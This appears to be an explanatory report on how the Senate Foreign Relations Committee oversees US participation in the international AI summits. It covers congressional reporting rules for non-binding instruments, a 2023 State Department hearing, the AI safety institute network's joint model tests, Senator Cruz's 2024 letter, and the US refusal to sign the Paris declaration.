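# The Senate Foreign Relations Committee and US participation in the international AI summits

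## The committee's powers and the first summit, Bletchley Park 2023

The international AI summits are meetings where governments discuss the risks and uses of artificial intelligence, with companies and researchers attending, and then endorse a joint summit declaration. The declaration is a political statement and creates no legal duty. Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea followed in May 2024, France in February 2025 and India in February 2026. The United States endorsed the first two declarations and refused to endorse the third, in Paris. It endorsed the fourth, in New Delhi, and Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* called that endorsement noteworthy after the Paris refusal.

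The US Senate Committee on Foreign Relations ("the committee") is the main body in Congress that oversees this kind of diplomacy. It examines treaties before the full Senate votes on them, holds hearings on the president's nominees for ambassador and other diplomatic posts, and oversees the State Department, the American foreign ministry. Its chair comes from the majority party, and the senior member from the minority party is called the ranking member.

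### Treaties, declarations and the Case-Zablocki Act

The Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to consent before a president can ratify a treaty, so 34 senators can block one when all 100 are present. The Senate has a share in the decision because a treaty commits the country under international law, may take effect as domestic law, and usually remains in force after the president who negotiated it leaves office.

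A summit declaration is not legally binding, and presidents treat joining one as ordinary diplomacy. Their lawyers trace the power to do so to Article II of the Constitution, which establishes the presidency. The courts have not settled how far that power extends. At least one appeals court has held that Article II covers non-binding commitments to foreign companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). But the Supreme Court declined to rule on the executive's broader claim to exclusive authority over diplomatic relations.

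An executive agreement binds the country, unlike a declaration, but does not go to the Senate as a treaty. By the early 1970s, members of Congress suspected, with reason, that presidents were using these agreements to avoid them. A congressional subcommittee set up in 1969 had discovered military aid and base agreements that Congress knew nothing about. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 therefore required the Secretary of State to send Congress the text of every executive agreement within 60 days of its entry into force. The law did not cover non-binding texts for another fifty years.

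Congress brought non-binding international instruments under its reporting rules through an amendment to the annual defense bill in December 2022. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee completed its report on the amendment after the Senate passed the bill on December 15. In it, the committee explained that these instruments had multiplied while Congress had "increasingly less visibility" into them. The new rules took effect on September 19, 2023, six weeks before the Bletchley summit.

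They apply to a "qualifying non-binding instrument", which must meet two conditions. First, the United States must be negotiating, signing or carrying out the text with a foreign government, an international organization or another foreign entity. Second, either the text "could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact" on US foreign policy, or the chair or ranking member of the committee or its House counterpart has written to the Secretary of State about it. State Department regulations direct officials to judge significance by factors such as whether the text matters to relations with another country, would require changes to US law, or interests Congress or the public. Texts concluded under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies are exempt.

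Under the significance test, the people who negotiated a text make the first decision about whether it qualifies. According to *International Commitments* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), the State Department's treaty office asks every federal agency and every bureau of the department for qualifying instruments at the end of each month. It may then discuss with them whether a text meets the test. The department sends the list and the texts to the committee, its House counterpart and the party leaders in both chambers. Unless an exception applies, it must also publish each text within 120 days of the instrument taking effect.

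The other route is open to any one of the committee's leaders. In April 2025 the ranking member used it to request the arrangements under which El Salvador was detaining people the United States had removed, and the department included the diplomatic notes, which the public had not seen, in its May report. A request about a summit declaration would achieve much less, since the host government normally publishes the text at once. The committee would gain a statement of legal authority, but the Congressional Research Service found that the department had relied on Article II alone in every such statement published through July 2026. Neither route gives the committee a vote, and the duty to report begins only once governments have finalized the text.

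### What the monthly lists show

It is unclear whether the State Department ever reported the Bletchley, Seoul or New Delhi declaration to Congress as a qualifying non-binding instrument. If the department considered them qualifying, the reports were due by the end of December 2023, June 2024 and March 2026, respectively.

The State Department's *Information described in 1 USC 112b(a)(1)(A)(iii) and (B)(iii)* (2026), which went to Congress on January 30, 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit, gives some idea of what the department reports. Five of its twelve entries concern the transfer of third-country nationals from the United States, and five are health arrangements with African governments. Another is a joint fact sheet from the annual meeting of American and Australian ministers, which is much closer in kind to a summit declaration than to a negotiated memorandum. The department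 has also reported at least one multilateral text on AI, a Political Understanding on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. So neither the subject nor the informality of a summit declaration would obviously keep it off the lists, though this doesn't show that officials listed one.

The department's late and scattered reporting makes the question harder to answer. GAO counted 311 agreements and instruments that the department reported between October 2023 and March 2025, a period that includes both the Bletchley and Seoul summits. A quarter of the non-binding instruments reached Congress late. The department missed the 120-day publication deadline about half the time, and it posts the texts and the statements of legal authority on four web pages that readers cannot search together by country, agency or subject. A declaration missing from the list for the expected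 month could therefore appear on a later one.

CREW (2026), a Washington watchdog group, and the legal publication Lawfare sued on March 6, 2026, seeking an order to post all the agreement texts that the department had not published. The suit also names Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who was on the committee at the time of Bletchley.

### The Bletchley declaration

Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, convened the AI Safety Summit on November 1 and 2, 2023, at Bletchley Park, the country house where British codebreakers had worked during the Second World War. The governments issued their declaration on the first day. *29 Countries Reach Agreement on AI Risks and Opportunities*, by the law firm Hunton, lists 29 signatories, including the United States, Britain, China and the European Union.

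The signatories focused on "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and certain narrower systems that could do comparable harm. They accepted that such models might cause serious, even catastrophic, damage, either through deliberate misuse or because developers had failed to make them behave as intended. They were particularly concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. The governments planned to identify shared risks and build a common scientific understanding of them. Each would then develop its own proportionate policies, cooperating where appropriate and accepting that national approaches might differ.

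That last allowance was a large part of why so many countries could sign. No government promised to pass a law, stop a model or admit an inspector. Countries that already regulated AI closely could sign alongside those that planned to rely on voluntary promises from companies.

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, two days before the summit opened. The order required AI firms to report the risks their technology could pose, according to ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval*. The G7 released a code of conduct for AI developers, also on October 30. In London on November 1, Vice President Kamala Harris argued that governments should address the harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination and fabricated images, as well as possible catastrophes. She announced a US AI Safety Institute, draft rules for federal agencies' use of AI, and wider international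 support for an American-led political declaration on military AI. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo presented the institute at Bletchley.

The institute was a national body inside the Commerce Department, not a US-led international one as ITPro described it, and the second Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Sunak launched a British counterpart at the same time. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared the two. The British institute was to concentrate on frontier research, with priority access to powerful computers, and share its findings with friends and competitors. The American one was mainly to help carry out domestic policy, with foreign partnerships a secondary task.

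The choice of department mattered for the committee because Commerce's technical agencies answer to a different Senate panel, the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Although the summit was diplomacy, the most concrete thing the United States brought to it was largely outside the Foreign Relations Committee's jurisdiction.

The declaration was diplomatically new because China signed it. China and the United States endorsed the same account of what advanced AI might do while the United States was using export controls (legal limits on selling certain goods abroad) to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. The two policies are compatible, since a government can agree with a rival about a danger and still try to slow the rival down. But the signature is poor evidence of how China would behave, because the declaration required so little of its signatories.

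### The hearing of November 15, 2023

Thirteen days after the summit closed, the committee questioned two State Department officials about AI. The transcript is in the committee's *U.S. Leadership on Artificial Intelligence in an Era of Strategic Competition* (2024). Matthew Graviss, the department's chief data and AI officer, spoke about its internal use of the technology. Nathaniel Fick, the ambassador-at-large who ran its Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy, had attended the summit and spoke about foreign policy.

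Senator Benjamin Cardin, the Maryland Democrat who chaired the committee, said in his opening statement that discussion of AI had so far focused too narrowly on the military and the private sector. He said the State Department "must be a leader in global AI governance efforts" and that Congress, "this committee in particular", had to be central to guiding American policy. The ranking member, James Risch, an Idaho Republican, wanted the United States to work with its allies on standards for how AI is used around the world, and to identify the sensitive technologies that China would try to steal. Cardin remarked that the two opening statements were so similar that he and Risch might combine some of their staff.

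They also had similar concerns. Fick had described a policy based on voluntary commitments that the White House had obtained from leading AI companies and that the administration hoped to spread abroad. Cardin replied that voluntary standards work "up to a point", and asked whether the United States was relying on its own example or seeking enforceable international guardrails. Fick defended the voluntary approach as a quick first step that would not harm innovation. Cardin responded that China, Russia and North Korea were not following such guidelines, and asked what would give them a reason to.

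Fick answered that the United States should innovate faster than its competitors and use export controls on the most advanced semiconductors to keep the key enabling technology from adversaries. He said it should also build a broad coalition around norms of responsible behavior, so that a state that broke them would visibly place itself outside the group. The administration did not expect adversaries to comply, he said, but the norms gave the United States the legitimacy to call out violators.

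Risch was unpersuaded, and asked whether "anybody here think[s] that China or Russia are going to voluntarily comply" with norms against their own interest. The senator cited Russia's disregard for the United Nations and China's record on patents, and drew a comparison with the early internet, when people had expected far better conduct from governments than they got. To Risch, AI looked even harder to police, because countries that misbehave in public would hardly do better "in a laboratory with the door closed and locked".

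Fick corrected Risch, saying that the commitments then in force bound companies, not states. But the administration wanted them to become the basis of codes for governments, so Risch's objection still applied to where the policy was heading. Fick also conceded that controlling access to this kind of software was "somewhere between very difficult and impossible", and said that if an isolated and impoverished North Korea could build nuclear weapons, it could certainly develop sophisticated software.

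This concession means his answer depends heavily on its second part. A government can restrict the sale of chips even when it can't restrict code, because chips are physical goods that only a few companies make, but the policy works only while an adversary needs those particular chips. On norms, Fick and Risch both expected China and Russia to ignore rules that didn't suit them. Fick thought the rules were still worth having for their effect on everyone else. Risch didn't fully address that argument, and Fick gave no example of a violator changing its conduct after being called out.

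Cardin, the chairman, wanted something firmer. He said Congress had often encouraged or required administrations to punish bad actors abroad, citing sanctions, and might have to act on AI "on our own" if the department did not come back with recommendations. President Biden was due to meet China's president, Xi Jinping, that day, and press reports suggested a pledge to limit AI in nuclear weapons systems. Robert Menendez, the New Jersey Democrat who had chaired the committee until that September, asked how anyone would check that China had kept such a pledge. Fick called this exactly the right question and referred it to colleagues elsewhere in the department.

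Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, was more concerned about the European Union, which was finishing its AI Act, a law that sorts uses of AI by risk. He feared that American companies would have to build their products around it. Fick shared much of that view. He said that the first draft predated ChatGPT and that the act as it stood would hamper law enforcement cooperation, protect intellectual property poorly and discourage people from founding AI businesses in Europe. He had been making this case to Germany's communications minister and, the week before, to President Emmanuel Macron of France.

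Ricketts then asked whether Britain, the summit's host, was leaning toward the European model or the American one. Fick answered that Sunak's government was "leaning very strongly toward our model" and that the two countries were very close. He had an interest in this being true, but his answer shows that he saw a British-led summit as a friendly place for the United States to promote light regulation before the EU had settled its rules.

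Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, hoped that Australia would also align with the United States and the United Kingdom, because the three countries were planning joint work on military AI. Fick pointed out that Australia had signed the Bletchley text, "and so I think we are fully aligned". That is weak evidence of alignment, because China had signed it too.

Todd Young, an Indiana Republican who had helped organize the Senate's own briefings on AI, asked the question most relevant to the summits. He said governments had discussed AI in "countless forums", from the G7 to the recent meeting in Britain, and he found the American approach hard to follow. He asked whether the department meant to work through existing international institutions, convene special gatherings or make agreements with one country at a time, and what part American companies would play. Bletchley was a special gathering,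 and the host had drawn up the guest list. Earlier in the hearing, Fick had described the department's general habit as "variable geometry", which meant choosing the partners and the forum to suit each task. This approach lets an administration move freely between forums, but a committee then has no fixed institution whose budget or membership it can oversee.

An exchange between Fick and Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, suggested that the State Department lacked the leading role Cardin wanted for it. The Office of the US Trade Representative had just withdrawn American support for rules on the free flow of data in World Trade Organization negotiations. Van Hollen thought the decision helped authoritarian governments and asked whether anyone had consulted Fick, whose bureau promoted an open internet abroad. Fick replied that he had "read about the decision in the press."

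## Seoul and the network of AI safety institutes, 2024

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit in Seoul on May 21 and 22, 2024. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration, in which they called for compatible national AI rules. On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative adopted a separate statement on safety, innovation and inclusion. The United States endorsed both texts. China had signed the Bletchley declaration but did not endorse either Seoul text.

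The leaders also issued the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science, which had a more practical result: a global network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced during the summit that the US institute would help launch the network, and her department published a plan for the institute's own work at the same time. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the think tank CSIS, treats the Seoul statement as the network's founding document. The first members included Kenya, which had not signed the statement, but not Germany or Italy, which had.

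### The San Francisco meeting

The network met for the first time in San Francisco on November 20 and 21, 2024, two weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election. The Commerce and State Departments co-hosted the meeting. The ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The US AI Safety Institute served as chair.

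The institute's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), said in its 2024 fact sheet on the launch that the United States hoped to "avoid a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation", an aim that a Republican critic of European regulation could have endorsed.

The members agreed on a mission statement that, like a summit declaration, was not binding. They described the network as a forum for technical experts to reach a common understanding of AI risks and how to reduce them. They planned to work on safety research, good practice in testing, common ways of interpreting test results, and sharing information with countries at all stages of development. They also listed six qualities a risk assessment should have, including transparency and reproducibility, but did not specify how to achieve them.

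Governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million, by NIST's count, for research on synthetic (AI-generated) content, with child sexual abuse images and fraud among the main worries. The United States designated $3.8 million through USAID, its foreign aid agency. The Knight Foundation promised $3 million, South Korea $1.8 million a year for four years, and Australia about $1.4 million a year. Two smaller donors together added $1.25 million. These sums match the announced total only if one counts a single year of the Korean and Australian money. The American money also covered training and the use of AI in countries that received US aid. The second Trump administration dismantled USAID in 2025.

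The network gave the Foreign Relations Committee a stronger basis for involvement than Bletchley had, because the committee also oversees foreign aid. But the Commerce Department's institute chaired the network and was responsible for the technical work.

### The first joint test

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone can download, to see whether separate governments would get the same results. They used three public benchmarks: grade-school math problems, a reading test with some unanswerable questions (to see whether the model would invent answers), and questions in fourteen languages. The network acknowledged in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* that the first two were probably too easy to separate good models from better ones.

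On the math problems, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but their results differed. The American team scored the model at 96.4% and the British team at 94.8%, while Singapore's first score was 89.9%. The teams swapped code, read one another's transcripts, and traced the gap to differences in the limit on answer length and in how the software picked out the final answer. Once those settings matched, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

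Scores varied more on the reading test, this time because of the testers' choices rather than faults. On a measure that combines precision and completeness, the model scored 82.7 in the American test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's. The American team had tuned its instructions to the benchmark and let the model reason before answering. The other two gave basic instructions, though Singapore added four examples. A government that set a legal threshold of 80 on such a test would therefore have to specify how much effort testers should put into prompting the model, or the same model could pass or fail depending on who tested it.

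Only the American institute ran the language test. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, which have less training text. None of the three benchmarks measured dangerous capabilities, so the exercise served more to check the institutes' testing than to evaluate the model.

### From the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The department also told CAISI to represent American interests abroad and guard against unnecessary foreign regulation of US technology. Its technical work changed less than the new name suggests. In San Francisco it had already announced a taskforce with the Defense and Energy Departments, among others,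 to test models for national security risks.

The joint tests continued without the United States. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) lists the network's nine other members as participants in the second exercise. They tested two models in ten languages and found that safeguards were usually somewhat weaker outside English. The same nine members ran a third exercise, on AI agents, in July 2025. It is unclear whether the United States was absent as a matter of policy or as a side effect of the reorganization, because CAISI stayed in the network and hosted its next meeting, in San Diego in December 2025.

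At that meeting the members dropped "safety" from the network's name. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Britain has kept that role through 2026.

The main American contribution in 2026 has been CAISI's draft guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models, NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited public comments on the draft until March 31. NIST (2026) wrote in February that the preliminary consensus from San Diego reflected many of CAISI's efforts, and that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

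The British coordinators support the American agency's account of its own influence, which might otherwise seem self-serving. The network completed its first guidance on good practice around the time of its July 2026 meeting in Seoul, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) credits the American document above all other existing guidance. The network's text covers the model settings and scoring rules that had skewed the 2024 comparison. American officials thus had a large influence on the first common text even though they no longer led the network.

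CAISI is in a weaker position at home. In October 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its findings on AI systems, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Members of Congress began asking in August why it had stopped publishing them. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

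The administration also plans to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited a report by the news site The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The Foreign Relations Committee oversees neither man's office.

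### Senator Cruz's letter to the Attorney General

On November 21, 2024, the day the San Francisco meeting ended, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland about foreign influence on American AI policy. Cruz signed as ranking member of the Commerce Committee, which he would chair from January. He also sat on the Foreign Relations Committee, and two of his complaints fell within its jurisdiction.

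Cruz attacked an invitation-only conference in San Francisco that began as the network's meeting closed. The British AI Safety Institute held it with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research nonprofit. In the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, Cruz distinguished the conference from the network's meeting. But he called the British institute a regulator, although it had no regulatory powers, and accused European governments of moving to "regulate within the United States". The conference dealt with the kind of safety frameworks that sixteen AI companies had volunteered at the Seoul summit to write.

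Cruz first objected that the administration was coordinating with Britain and the EU without "explicit direction from Congress". Congress had not ordered these particular arrangements, but in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 it had told the president to support cooperation with strategic allies on the research and assessment of trustworthy AI. In March 2024 it had also provided up to $10 million for the US institute. Presidents, moreover, read Article II as allowing them to conduct non-binding diplomacy without such direction.

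Cruz's complaint about the US-UK agreement on model testing was more serious. The two governments had signed a memorandum in April 2024 to align their methods and carry out at least one joint test, and Cruz wrote that the administration had not given it to Congress. The amended Case-Zablocki Act was already in force, so if the memorandum was a qualifying non-binding instrument, the State Department had to send it to the Foreign Relations Committee by the end of May.

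However, Cruz did not mention the act, and his only source for the claim was a Council of Europe press release about a different agreement, which could not show what Congress had received. Rather than write to the Attorney General, he could more simply have asked Risch, the Foreign Relations Committee's ranking member, to request the memorandum.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law was a different agreement. The Council is a human rights organization of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Unlike the summit declarations, the convention is legally binding on the countries that ratify it. They must ensure that public authorities use AI in ways consistent with human rights and democracy, but they have more leeway with private companies and need not apply the convention to national security.

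The United States signed the treaty on September 5, 2024. Cruz wrote that the administration had "entered into" it and had failed to submit it to the Senate. "Entered into" is an overstatement, because signing a convention of this kind does not make a country a party to it. He also listed the other participants as the EU and ten other non-member states. Those were the non-members that negotiated the text, and of the ten states, only Israel signed that day.

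Cruz was right that the Senate had not received the convention, the only arrangement in the letter on which the Foreign Relations Committee might have had a vote. But only eleven weeks had passed, and a president has no deadline for submitting a treaty. The administration also had little reason to hurry, since Republicans already had enough seats to block the treaty and were about to take control of the Senate.

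Lastly, Cruz argued that GovAI should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. The act applies to those who engage in political activities in the United States at the request, or under the direction or control, of a foreign principal, or with most of their funding from one. Cruz had reasonable evidence of political activity, since GovAI had commented on federal AI policy and spoken at a Senate forum, and its staff had met policymakers in Washington. He also argued that the act's exemption for academic work protects only organizations that do nothing else.

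Cruz had little evidence that GovAI was acting for someone else. He noted that it was based in Britain, that most of its directors and officers were foreign citizens, and that it collaborated with the British institute on research and the conference. Collaboration alone does not show that GovAI took orders from the British government, and Cruz cited no instruction or payment. He might have done better to argue that GovAI was the foreign principal and its small American branch the agent. He came close when he called the centre a "principal of a foreign agent", but then concluded that the centre itself should register.

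Cruz asked the Justice Department for its records on GovAI by December 12. In FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*, a spokesperson for the centre said it was "strictly independent" and would cooperate fully with the authorities if required. The Justice Department had not answered FedScoop's questions when the article appeared.

### The bill to put the institute into law

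Other senators wanted Congress to give the US institute a firmer basis. Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, had introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in April 2024. Her cosponsors were John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, and two Republicans, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Todd Young of Indiana. Young, like Cruz, sat on both the Commerce and Foreign Relations Committees.

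The bill would have written the institute into law and given it a mandate to develop voluntary standards. It would also have required the administration to seek a coalition with like-minded governments on AI standards, a requirement close to the explicit direction that Cruz found missing. SIIA, a software and information industry trade group, urged Congress to pass the bill so that the institute could lead abroad as well as at home.

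The Commerce Committee approved the bill in July 2024, but the full Senate never voted on it, and it expired when that Congress ended on January 3, 2025. Five months later, Lutnick changed the institute's name and mission with an announcement. If the bill had passed, he would have had to work within a mission set by Congress or ask Congress to change it.

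## Paris 2025: Vance's speech and the unsigned declaration

France hosted the third summit, the AI Action Summit, in Paris on February 10 and 11, 2025, with India as co-host. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to talk more about investment and the use of AI than about its dangers. Britain's Bletchley summit had room for 100 people representing 30 countries, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, while more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries came to Paris.

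Three weeks after President Trump took office, Vice President JD Vance led the American delegation, on his first foreign trip in the job. Reuters' *Exclusive-Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025), published three days before the summit, cited three unnamed sources who said the US AI Safety Institute's technical staff would not attend. The institute had chaired the first meeting of the international network three months earlier. According to Digital Watch's *US AI Safety Institute staff left out of Paris summit delegation*, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy planned to send Lynne Parker, its principal deputy director, and Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser. The administration had dropped plans to send officials from the Commerce and Homeland Security Departments.

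A new administration might leave its predecessor's experts behind for practical reasons, so the delegation's makeup alone is weak evidence of its policy. But it mattered for the Foreign Relations Committee, which had questioned the State Department ambassador who attended Bletchley after that summit. Parker and Krishnan worked for the White House, whose advisers seldom testify to Congress.

### Vance's speech

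Vance spoke for about fifteen minutes on February 11. According to Roll Call's transcript, *Remarks* (2025), he said his subject was "AI opportunity" and not safety, which the Bletchley summit had been named for. He argued that restricting AI now would favor incumbent companies and paralyze a very promising technology.

He then listed four aims. The administration would keep American AI the "gold standard" and make the United States the partner of choice for other countries. It would resist excessive regulation, which he said could kill the industry just as it was taking off. It would keep AI free from ideological bias and not let anyone turn American systems into tools of censorship. Finally, it would make sure AI created jobs for American workers.

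Vance began by saying that the United States had every part of AI technology, from chip design to applications, and that the administration would ensure that companies built the most powerful systems there with American chips. He said America also wanted to work with other countries, and that trust between partners required "international regulatory regimes" that encouraged AI instead of strangling it. He wanted international rules to be light but, at least in this speech, did not reject them altogether.

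Vance then objected to European technology law. He said that some foreign governments were reportedly thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and that America "cannot and will not accept that". His two examples were EU laws. He said the Digital Services Act, which makes online platforms moderate content, forced American companies to police "so-called misinformation". He also said the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, imposed endless legal costs on small firms, and that some had simply blocked European users. Neither is an AI law, and Vance did not name the EU's AI Act.

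He also complained that friendly countries were losing their industry and driving reliable power off their grids, when AI needed both. He said the future of AI would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not "by hand-wringing about safety". He added that when a very large company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rule would help the public or the company. That is a fair question, because a large firm can absorb the cost of a rule that would put a small one out of business. It justifies examining each rule, but it doesn't show that safety rules in general are a trick.

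Vance then warned that some authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their military intelligence and surveillance, capture foreign data and spread propaganda. He said the United States would protect its AI and chips from theft and work with allies to close off adversaries' access to them. He reminded the audience of the cheap, subsidized cameras and 5G equipment that such governments had exported, and said that partnership with them meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". Vance never mentioned China, but Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, took him to mean it. The month before, the Chinese company DeepSeek had alarmed American investors with a capable and freely available model.

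Vance ended his speech by saying that he expected AI to assist workers rather than replace them, and by telling a story about holding the Marquis de Lafayette's sword, which he said was dangerous only in the wrong hands. He acknowledged that his approach did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", but said that "focus matters".

In *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, welcomed the speech as a rejection of Europe's risk-averse regulation. Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute called it "a 180-degree turnaround" from the Biden administration, in *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, a Financial Times report reposted by Unique Tokens. McBride was right about safety, but the change was smaller on Europe and China, since Fick had also criticized the AI Act and supported chip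 controls at the committee's 2023 hearing.

The Europeans were also closer to Vance than his speech suggested. Macron favored cutting red tape too, but he argued after Vance had left that people would reject AI they could not trust, and that "we need these rules" for the technology to advance. EU officials were also pressing Trump to lift an American restriction. The Biden administration had limited sales of advanced AI chips to some member states, as Bloomberg's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI* (2025) noted.

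### What the declaration asked of its signatories

Vance did not mention the summit declaration, the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. The Prime Minister of Canada published the text with a list of signatories. They affirmed six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to reduce the gap between rich and poor countries
- AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"
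- innovation without too much market concentration
- good effects on jobs and growth
- sustainability "for people and the planet"
- closer international cooperation on governance

The declaration's practical steps were modest, and none obliged a government to change its laws. Founding members had launched a platform and incubator for AI in the public interest, which would support shared data, computing and training. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, to be run with the International Energy Agency, and saw a need for a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. They also reaffirmed plans for a global dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel, which UN members had already agreed to in the Global Digital Compact of 2024.

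The declaration dealt with safety in one short paragraph. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity". The declaration contained no warning of catastrophic harm comparable to the one made at Bletchley.

Canada's list has 60 signatories: 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* gives 61 and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64, perhaps because some governments added their names late. The United States and Britain were the only members of the AI safety institute network that did not sign. Judging by the number of countries at the summit, many others did not sign either, but these two had done the most to start the series.

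China signed the declaration. This should not have been very surprising, since China had signed a text at Bletchley that expressed much more worry about AI, but the Associated Press called it "a surprise move" in a report carried by Newsday.

### The American and British reasons

The United States declined to give its reasons for not signing the declaration, according to the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine. The explanations in circulation therefore come from other people, and some are better supported than others.

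The most direct evidence comes from an official of a signatory country who attended the talks over the text. The official told the Financial Times, in the report that Unique Tokens reposted, that language about multilateralism had put the Americans off. The newspaper cited the priority on international governance as an example. CSIS added that the United States had reportedly disliked the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. That is plausible, because Trump had already ordered an end to federal diversity programs and withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement, but no American official confirmed it.

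Other accounts drew the reasons for the refusal from Vance's speech. Hallam quoted him on excessive regulation, ideological bias and censorship. The declaration did not propose any regulation, however, which weakens this explanation, and it shared some of Vance's aims, such as room for innovation, competition for the biggest companies and benefits for workers. The clearest conflict was over "information integrity", which is close to the "so-called misinformation" that Vance did not want companies to police.

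Britain did give reasons for not signing. A government spokesperson said the declaration "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Baroness Twycross (2025), a minister, repeated this almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords that July. She added that Britain agreed with much of the text and had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. So Britain did not object in principle to the environmental theme that had reportedly bothered the Americans. Britain wanted the declaration to include clearer language on global governance, while the United States apparently wanted less language on that subject.

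A Downing Street spokesperson denied that it had followed Washington, saying "This isn't about the US". Some observers still found the explanation unconvincing. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. A person close to the government told the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive", which is hard to reconcile with the complaint that it was unclear. UKAI, a trade body, cautiously welcomed the refusal and said it would preserve opportunities to work with American partners. However, the government's interest in security was probably genuine, since it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute within days of the summit.

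### The reaction in Congress

Republican leaders in Congress, including committee leaders, applauded Vance's remarks about reducing barriers to innovation, according to the *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025) from FGS Global, a communications consultancy. They were praising his position on regulation, so their reaction doesn't show what they thought of the decision not to sign the declaration.

Senator Cruz, who sat on the Foreign Relations Committee and now chaired the Commerce Committee, took a similar position that spring. In the Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th*, he said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The witnesses were senior executives of OpenAI, Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Cruz wanted them to help find ways to remove restraints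 on the AI supply chain. He had already attacked European regulation in his letter to the Attorney General before Trump took office, so his words in the spring are weak evidence that he was responding to Paris.

The Senate Commerce Committee held the hearing on Michael Kratsios's nomination to run the White House science office, which had supplied delegates for the summit. That gave it a stronger claim than the Foreign Relations Committee to question the office.

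Risch had become chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee in January, with Jeanne Shaheen, a New Hampshire Democrat, as ranking member. It is unclear whether either of them, or the committee as a whole, took a position on the refusal to sign.

The amended Case-Zablocki Act does not require the State Department to report a declaration that the president has declined to join, or to explain why he declined. The committee could still ask for an explanation by writing to Secretary of State Rubio or calling one of his officials to a hearing.

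European governments had more say over the same text. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that all the member states' delegations voted to endorse it on February 6, four days before the summit opened. The Council classed it as a non-binding instrument, or "NBI", much as it might have been classed under American law. Governments, not parliaments, cast these votes, but they did so before the EU joined the declaration, while any report to American senators comes afterwards.

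### The case for and against signing

Some of the declaration's harshest critics wanted more action on AI risk. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the subject, urged countries not to sign because the text was vague and unambitious. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". On this view, signing a weak text makes it easier for the next host to write another one, and Britain came close to making this argument when it explained why it did not sign.

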